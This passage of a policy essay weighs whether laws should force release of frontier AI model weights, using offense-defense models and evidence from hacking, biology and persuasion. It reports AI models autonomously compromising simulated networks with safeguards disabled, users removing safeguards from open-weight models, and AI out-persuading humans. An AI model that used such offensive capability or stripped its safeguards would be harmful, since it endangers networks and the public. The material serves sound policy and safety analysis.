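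But no cap on shares would meet Leahy's objection. With both measures in force, every actor in the example remains above the harm threshold, and the small ones may be further above it because they bought some of A's hardware. Only an absolute limit would bring them back below it. At ordinary efficiency, any limit under 150 units would work. Once A's methods are public, the limit has to be under 15, or under 5 if software then improves threefold. Forced release therefore makes an absolute limit like Leahy's much harder to maintain, although it makes a cap on shares like Hotz's work better.

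*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a tight limit on hardware would also encourage researchers to find methods that need less of it. If so, a permanent duty to publish would give each of these methods to everyone, including people with only a few machines, and the regulator would have to lower the limit again. The order would matter for a government that wanted both measures anyway, because it could raise a limit that turned out to be too strict but couldn't take back published methods.

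## How the balance of attack and defence bears on the choice

Sharing software could meet only the first of Leahy's two conditions for a cap on shares of compute. The second was that a gain in capability must not help attackers more than defenders. Hotz had raised this issue in his opening statement, saying it was unclear whether AI would resemble cryptography, which favours defenders for now, or nuclear bombs, which favour attackers. Anyone with a laptop can encrypt a message that a government with a warehouse full of computers can't read, whereas a single nuclear bomb can destroy a city and nobody has a reliable way to stop it.

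He also disliked the comparison with bombs because a bomb can only destroy, whereas intelligence might let people live forever or settle the galaxy. But a technology can bring enormous benefits and still make attack easier than defence, so this argument supports having AI more than it supports giving it to everyone.

### A weapon anyone could build

Leahy tested Hotz's position with an extreme case in which someone with pliers and duct tape could build a device in a kitchen that sets off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would kill everyone instantly. No defence would be possible. Leahy said he wasn't claiming that we live in such a world, but he asked whether Hotz would still want to distribute power widely if we did.

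Hotz answered that if attack has the advantage, we are dead no matter what. He thought this might explain why nobody has found signs of other civilisations. Leahy took him to be choosing a policy on the assumption that attack does not have the advantage, because otherwise nothing anyone does will matter. Leahy preferred to assume that attack does have the advantage and ask whether people could still survive. He thought they could if they coordinated well enough that nobody built the device, at least until humanity had spread across space. Hotz said this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" and that he would rather die.

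The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a similar idea the vulnerable world hypothesis. An essay in Aeon compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that almost certainly destroys civilisation unless governments police and cooperate to an unprecedented degree. The essay leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. He wonders whether governments would respond by trying to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electrical current. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply by the economist Robin Hanson (2018), quotes that passage. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about the costs of relying too much on governance.

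Hotz and Leahy disagree partly about probabilities. Let *w* be the probability that a weapon like Leahy's is possible and within reach, and *c* the probability that coordination would prevent its use. Let *V* be the value of surviving under that coordination, and *L* what the coordination costs us if there was never any such weapon. Coordinating is worthwhile if

*w* × *c* × *V* > (1 − *w*) × *L*

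If *c* is zero, the left side is zero too, and Hotz is right to plan for the safer world. But *c* doesn't have to be large for Leahy to be right. If *w* is 10% and *c* is 30%, coordination is worthwhile as long as the loss it causes is less than about 3.3% of the value of surviving. If *w* is only 0.1% and *c* is still 30%, the loss must be less than about 0.03%.

They also disagree about values, which affect *V*. Hotz thinks life under the necessary government would be worse than death. That makes *V* negative, so no estimate of the danger could persuade him, though evidence might persuade him that coordination needn't be so harsh. Leahy compared coordination to joining a pact in which each member gives up only the freedom to build doomsday devices. Hotz conceded that people could keep such a pact within a "Dunbar number", roughly the 150 people anyone can know well, but doubted it would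 work with more.

This concession makes forced release harder to defend. By Hotz's own estimate, the leading laboratories and even Leahy's hundred actors are few enough to make a pact, but the people who download a published model are too many. If that model later turned out to make a terrible weapon easy to build, governments could control it only by watching everyone who might have a copy. Such surveillance would be much closer to the tyranny Hotz feared than a rule for a handful of companies would be. He would probably reply that the people he fears are the ones running those companies.

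A few minutes after suggesting that a doomsday device wasn't worth planning for, Hotz accepted that humanity will eventually discover one and that AI will bring the discovery forward. He still thought any attempt to pause would end worse than giving AI to everybody.

### How the number of actors changes the risk

A weapon that can be made in a kitchen is so dangerous partly because so many people could make it. The earlier calculation for runaway systems also applies to weapons. If each actor with a given model independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% with five actors, 9.5% with 100, 50% with 693 and over 99.9% with 10,000.

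The 0.1% is invented, but the example shows why the kind of release matters. Publishing training methods might add about a hundred actors, the number Leahy gives, while publishing weights could add many thousands.

Defences can change the result completely. The table compares having no defence with two different kinds.

| Actors | No defence | Defence that stops 99% of attempts | Defence with a 90% chance of stopping every attempt |
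|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10% |

In the third column, the defence has a separate chance of stopping each attempt. This makes 10,000 actors about as dangerous as a hundred would be with no defence. To make them no more dangerous than five, the defence would have to stop 1,999 of every 2,000 attempts. In the last column, the defence either works against everyone or fails against everyone, like a vaccine that may or may not protect against a new virus, so the risk levels off at 10% however many actors there are. Uncertainty about whether Leahy's kind of weapon exists is similar, since either everyone could build one or nobody could.

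Actors may not behave independently either, and correlation between them would make attempts rarer but larger. If 10,000 actors all run copies of ten models, and everyone with the same model behaves the same way, the chance of at least one attempt falls to about 1%. The average number of attempts is still ten, but they come a thousand at a time, and a defence that could stop one might not stop a thousand.

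Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. Most people don't want to kill anyone, so giving them a model adds little to the risk of a catastrophe. If 9,999 of 10,000 people are harmless and the other has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 10%. Publication then matters because it gives the model to that one person, who may be nothing like the people who had it before.

### When publication helps defenders

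Publishing a discovery helps people build defences as well as attacks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what decides which effect is stronger. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the largest version of GPT-2, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before telling the public.

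Publication helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it another way. The people who benefit most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that couldn't quite have found it on their own. Code helps less capable people, and weights help those who can't afford to train the model.

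Publishing knowledge helps defenders only if they don't already have it and are able to use it. Someone also has to look for a fix, a fix has to exist, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Software flaws tend to meet these last three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and computers install it automatically over the internet.

Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. He came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to abandon master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe's most extreme real example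 is uranium enrichment. Publishing the methods in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better bunkers.

They thought AI would often be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection might help, but an attacker can train a model to evade it. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor private calls, and it would mistake some real voices for fakes.

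From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, so even in those cases the other benefits of publication might outweigh the harm. Seger and colleagues later agreed with the comparison but stressed that it was tentative, because many factors affect the balance. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, called the balance for open models controversial and reported a prevailing view that publishing the models of the time posed no significant risk. Models have improved so much since then that this view is now mainly of historical interest.

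Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their argument applies especially strongly to a legal duty to release, because forced release is a decision for the whole field. A legislator who defends it by saying that other developers would soon publish anyway should not count those who would publish only because of the law.

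Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that similar reasoning applies to accidents, which are closer to what worries Leahy. Careless users take the place of attackers, and publication might give them a dangerous tool or alert them to its faults. But when the technology itself is faulty, its developer can sometimes fix it before anyone else gets it. A duty to publish as soon as training ends would leave no time for such a fix.

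### What happens when both sides get stronger

Publication would usually strengthen both attackers and defenders, but it may still shift the balance between them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later.

Their model of hacking shows this clearly. A computer system has *H* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, and each searches at random. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. The number the attacker can still use is, on average:

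*A* × (*H* − *D*) / *H*

Neither *A* nor *D* can be larger than *H*. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more to exploit. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly all of them, and the attacker's discoveries are mostly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army can't cover its whole border and the enemy attacks through the gaps. France's fortified Maginot Line did not run along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been one reason. Germany exploited this gap in the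 Second World War. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have filled it.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a set of conditions that are together enough to produce it. Defending any one point fully must stop attacks there, and the defender must have enough resources to defend every point fully. Until the defender has done so, there must be gaps the attacker can use. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. Leahy's weapon breaks the first condition, since no amount of defence stops it.

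Missile defence probably violates the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, five missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and fifty get through if it fires a hundred. The ship can't just fire far more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Greater investment by both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

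Even for hacking, a defender can reach the safe end of the table only by finding flaws faster than programmers add new ones. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also mention that it would help the defender if automatic tools tended to find the same flaws, because he would be more likely to have fixed the ones the attacker finds. Forced release could have this effect, because both sides would be searching with copies of the same model. Such similar copies might, however, be bad at restraining one another.

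A published model could help either attackers or defenders, depending on how many flaws each side can already find. If it raises that number from one to five for both sides, the attacker can use nearly three times as many flaws as before, but if it raises it from five to eight, the attacker can use about a third fewer. These figures assume that defenders adopt the model as fast as attackers do. If the attacker finds eight flaws while the defender still finds five, the attacker can use four, more than in any row of the table. The calculation also counts a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it, which favours defenders, since many organisations install patches late.

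A larger advantage for attackers isn't always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive armies to deter each other and any wars they fight are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly. This is a useful caution about relations between governments, but it gives little reason to worry less about a weapon that ends civilisation or a lone killer whom nobody can deter.

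### Who gains from a release

Attackers and defenders both vary a great deal in what they could get without a release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model around this difference. He starts with a finished model that people could use for good or harm, and compares four policies:

- controlled access, where the developer hosts the model or approves each user;
- a defender-first window, where chosen defenders get the model before the public does;
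- immediate release of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups use the model. Without access, sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect organisations, often with little money. Opportunistic adversaries have few other options and misuse a model mainly because it is easy to get.

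Commey gives the first two groups a rate at which they find adequate substitutes. In his baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group finds substitutes at a rate *λ*, its chance of still having none after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. A release helps only those who would still have had none, so the expected capability it adds is:

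*q* × *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If *q* is one unit for every group, Commey's baseline rates give these gains.

| Time since release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | About 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 1 |

Restricting the AI would therefore delay defenders more than the spies and criminals the restriction was meant to stop. This is the best argument for release in the model. But opportunists gain even more from release than defenders do, because restriction had kept them out almost completely.

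The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries is also sensitive to its assumptions. In his full baseline, Commey assumes that the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, at 1.10 units against 0.95 for defenders, and the two groups' gains after a year are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47. Nobody has measured how quickly either group really finds substitutes, but in an example where adversaries do so at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, adversaries gain 3.7 times as much from release as defenders.

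Opportunists may have more substitutes than the table shows. If a comparable open model appears within four to seven months, as recent measurements suggest, they can download it on the same day as everyone else, so a year later the original release gives them nothing they wouldn't have had anyway. Commey's model can't represent this because it treats each group's search as independent, which rules out events that help all groups at once. So the model is most useful for capabilities that open developers don't match quickly, which are also the ones where a duty to publish would matter most.

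### When adversaries would get it anyway

People often argue that there is no point in withholding a model that hostile states will obtain regardless. Commey works out how far this argument goes. In a simplified version of his model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, release becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than a threshold rate:

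*λ*\* = *ρ* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*)

The discount rate *ρ*, which measures how much less he counts future costs and benefits than present ones, is 0.35 a year. *θ* is the ratio of two yearly amounts. The numerator is how much worse release would be than control if sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute, and the denominator is the harm these adversaries would do if they had the capability.

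If *θ* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better as long as adversaries need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If *θ* is 0.9, release is better only if they need less than four months on average. If *θ* is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better even if adversaries get a substitute immediately.

Opportunistic misuse and permanent losses raise *θ*, while benefits to legitimate users and better defence lower it. Publishing the model could therefore be a mistake even if supporters of forced release are right that a foreign government will steal it. Commey concludes that if the government already has an equivalent, withholding the model no longer denies the government that capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough other misuse and permanent losses to outweigh what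 defenders and other users lose.

### Whether a head start would help

A defender-first window is meant to help defenders without helping adversaries. For this to work, the chosen defenders must put their protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If the defenders finish at a rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that they succeed is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

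Here *λ* is the adversaries' rate. In Commey's baseline *μ* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A three-month window then succeeds about 42% of the time, a six-month window 60% and a one-year window 70%. A longer window hardly helps, because the chance of success can never exceed about 72%. In the remaining cases, adversaries find a substitute first.

If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an endless one would do no better. A law guaranteeing defenders twelve months might therefore help them very little. Commey recommends tying the window to concrete progress, such as tested patches and protected systems. His formula treats all defenders as one representative group and omits the risk that one of them leaks the model, which would grow as more of them received it.

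### Which policy comes out best

Commey then compares all four policies by their total good and harm over time. With his baseline figures, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, followed by immediate release with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and release with minimal restrictions (−1.955). He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

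He repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions, varying thirteen inputs. Each policy was best in some of them.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | Where it tended to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Higher opportunistic misuse, but large benefits from wide access |
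| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries who find substitutes slowly |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little opportunistic misuse |

These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. When he used wider ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. The answer depended more on how many careless or malicious people would use the model because it was free than on how quickly spies would get it anyway. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest quarter of adversaries and the fastest.

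The comparison also depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. Commey accepts that sophisticated adversaries can remove them, but in his baseline they still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. That seems optimistic, because altered copies can spread easily. Even at 62%, his figures imply more than nine times as much opportunistic misuse under safeguarded release as under controlled access. Safeguarded release still scores better because he assumes it brings larger benefits and far more useful defensive work.

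Leahy would object most to how Commey handles permanent losses. Commey adds a single expected loss because nobody can recall the weights, and sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded release. If that figure nearly doubled, to about 0.73, controlled access would beat immediate safeguarded release. It would have to nearly triple before controlled access also beat the 1.72-year window. The figure is meant to include rare disasters, and nobody knows how likely those are, so reasonable people could easily disagree about it by more than a factor of three.

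The high discount rate also inflates the estimated benefit of the defender-first window. At 35% a year, postponing a release by 1.72 years cuts the weight of its permanent harm by about 45%, even if the harm itself is the same. That reduction would make sense if defences improved in the meantime, but Commey models that improvement separately. Someone who thinks a catastrophe in two years would be almost as bad as one today should give less credit to delay alone.

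Commey's results still count against one rule for every model. A duty to publish weights immediately would be wrong wherever controlled access or a defender-first window is best, and a ban on publishing would be wrong in many other cases. Commey also gives a reason not to leave the choice to developers. They may restrict access too much, because they earn subscription revenue from controlled access and don't bear the losses of the defenders they exclude. He thinks others may release too much, to weaken a competitor or make their own product the standard, because other people would bear the harm from misuse. A law that only forces release would correct the first problem but not the second.

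The model starts after the developer has finished its work, and it compares ways of releasing the weights while holding the publication of data and training code fixed. It therefore does not cover competitors learning the developer's methods and using them to build the next AI model. It also leaves out how a developer might act if it knew in advance that it would have to give its AI model away, including deciding not to train it.

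## What cybersecurity, biology and persuasion show

Commey had to guess how quickly defenders put protection in place and how many people would misuse a published model. Researchers have begun to measure some of this for hacking, biological weapons and manipulation. One model may be good at all three, but attackers and defenders need very different things in each field.

| Field | What an attacker needs | What a defender needs | How fast each can act |
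|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A capable model, computing time and a target on a network | Someone to write a repair, and everyone affected to install it | Attacks can take hours. A serious repair takes about two weeks to write and often much longer to reach every machine |
| Biology | Knowledge, materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Checks on suppliers, early detection, vaccines, treatments and protective equipment | Attacks need slow laboratory work. Most defences take months or years |
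| Persuasion | A model and a way to reach people | A way to spot manipulation without blocking honest argument | A conversation takes minutes. Nobody knows how fast a good defence could spread |

### How well models can attack networks

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attacker starts with some access and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

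In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap this large between the two versions would appear more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, so it probably was better. Epoch AI says Anthropic gave defenders the newer version.

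By December, AISI had built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models solved it without human help.

| AISI's report | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
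| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

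Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

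AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, as anyone who held the weights could do after a forced release. The test is therefore more representative of forced release than of the hosted versions, which have safeguards and monitoring.

These abilities are improving fast. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 it estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, although AISI had only six tasks longer than eight hours, too few to measure the newest models well.

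Attackers can also get more out of a model by paying for more compute. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of levelling off.

Criminals have so far used AI mainly to do familiar things faster. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and AI gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but it made the attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent. In November, the British prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI, though the government hadn't identified the tools.

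### Using the same ability for repair

Software makers can run the same kind of model on their own code, check the flaws it reports and fix them before anyone exploits them. AISI tried this on a copy of its research platform. In two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, instead of offering the model to the public. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at the start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

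Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first month, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. These figures come from the company that makes the model, but outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that the model reported in open-source software and judged about 91% of them to be real.

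By late May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that people could now find flaws faster than they could check, report and fix them.

Later figures for flaws of every severity in open-source software show a growing backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

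| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled, but the number waiting for a repair nearly tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by more than six for every new repair. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may not know about every repair.

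Even these figures count only the repairs that maintainers have written. People must still install them, and ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* points out that many old industrial systems are hard to patch. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, by tricking an employee or logging in with a stolen password.

### Why equal tools can favour the attacker

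The time needed for repairs can decide who gains from a release. Suppose a company puts a program online with a flaw that an attacker would find after 60 days. The company would find it after 30 days, take 14 days to write a repair and wait another 30 for customers to install it. Customers would therefore be exposed for 14 days, from day 60 to day 74.

If both sides then get a model that finds flaws ten times as fast, the attacker needs 6 days and the company 3, but the repair still takes 44 days to write and install. Customers are now exposed for 41 days. The model helps the attacker more because searching was most of his work, while most of the defender's work comes after the flaw is found.

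If the company could also write the repair in two days and customers installed it in one, there would be no exposure. Only the 14-day figure comes from real experience; it is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. But the example shows why the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

AI can also speed up repairs. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to accept the change. Wider access would therefore help many defenders. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Project Glasswing has reached only a tiny fraction of them.

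If OpenAI had to publish the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra today, all those defenders could use the model on their own or rented machines. Attackers could too, at a time when thousands of reported flaws had no known repair. Anthropic keeps the details of most unrepaired flaws private, but an attacker with a similar model might find some of them independently. The security company VulnCheck notes that different researchers using AI already sometimes report the same flaw.

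Attackers would probably gain more than defenders at first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking, so any delay before release is valuable only if people use it to make repairs. The delay is also likely to be short, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

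### Biology: what a model adds to a laboratory

A model can explain published research, suggest a plan or help work out why an experiment failed, but anyone making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The harder that work is to learn, the more this requirement protects the public, so a model that could teach it would weaken the protection.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, published in February 2026. Some had access to language models and others had only the internet. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

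With so few successes, the trial can't show whether the models helped people complete the core task. After seeing the results, the researchers also estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical individual task with a language model. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

This uncertainty grows when a project has several steps. If someone had to succeed at three independent tasks, and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, complete success would be about 2.7 times as likely. With the low or high end of the interval in place of 1.4, it would be 0.4 or 18 times as likely. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real tasks aren't independent and the trial found no such improvement in completing the core task.

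The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. It is much less informative about today's strongest models, or about trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and may need help only with ideas or planning. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Developers have also tested models directly. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to create the worst version that a hostile user might make. It trained the model for malicious tasks and then tested it, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than other models, open or closed, and released it. Users have since made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

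Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of test, but OpenAI's comparison wouldn't help with forced release, which would apply to the strongest model in the world. Comparing a planned open release with closed models also somewhat favors the open release, because criminals can use closed models only under whatever safeguards their owners impose.

Petropoulos and colleagues add that the comparison keeps changing, because each new model raises the standard for the next. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Unlike a legal duty to release, a legal duty to test before release would help with that problem.

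Anthropic's judgement of a stronger model was less comforting. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't easily check its reasoning. But the warning, if correct, applies directly to forced release of the weights, because anyone could then run Mythos 5 without safeguards.

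Hong's trial and Anthropic's judgement are compatible because they concern different people. A model might do little for a novice and still be very useful to a state laboratory. In Commey's terms, the novices are opportunists and the state laboratory is a sophisticated adversary, which might find help elsewhere anyway. The most worrying case would be a small, skilled group without a government's resources or spies. Publication could help such a group most, but neither the trial nor Anthropic's judgement shows how much.

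### Why biological defences take longer

A software company can test a fix on thousands of machines in an afternoon and can often withdraw it if it causes trouble. A new vaccine has to go through trials in people, because a mistake could injure them. Factories then have to make the doses and health workers deliver them. Even the first covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for a dose.

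AI may shorten the early part of this work. A researcher with a better model might design a promising vaccine in days, just as a programmer might find a flaw in hours, but the vaccine would still have to be tested, manufactured and delivered. In software, the slow part of defence takes weeks or months and more AI can help with it, while in biology much of it depends on how quickly human bodies respond and people can build things.

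Some biological defences can be put in place before an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and Petropoulos and colleagues want this screening to be stricter. Screening can stop a project before anyone falls ill, but only if a customer refused by one supplier can't go to another. Better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would help against many diseases, even if no one knows which to expect. But governments have to pay for both long before they are needed, and ventilation has to be improved building by building.

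If a developer had to publish the weights of its strongest model today, biological researchers would gain a useful tool, but their slowest tasks would take almost as long as before. Any attacker the model helped could start at once. The developer could also give the model to vaccine makers and public health laboratories without publishing it, and they would get most of the same benefit. The case for immediate publication is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, where far more defenders need to use the model on their own systems.

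The size of the danger remains very uncertain. If dangerous biological work depends mainly on practical skill that models can't teach, publishing the models might change little for years. But if that assumption is wrong, the public would be poorly protected.

### Persuasion: whether an AI can guard its owner

Hotz wanted a personal AI to protect him from machine-made spam and manipulation. His argument for sharing the strongest model is easier to accept for persuasion than for cybersecurity or biology, because each person would need an AI that could understand what a rival AI was doing.

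AI is already very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Ordinary people can't count on their experience with salesmen to protect them from AI persuasion.

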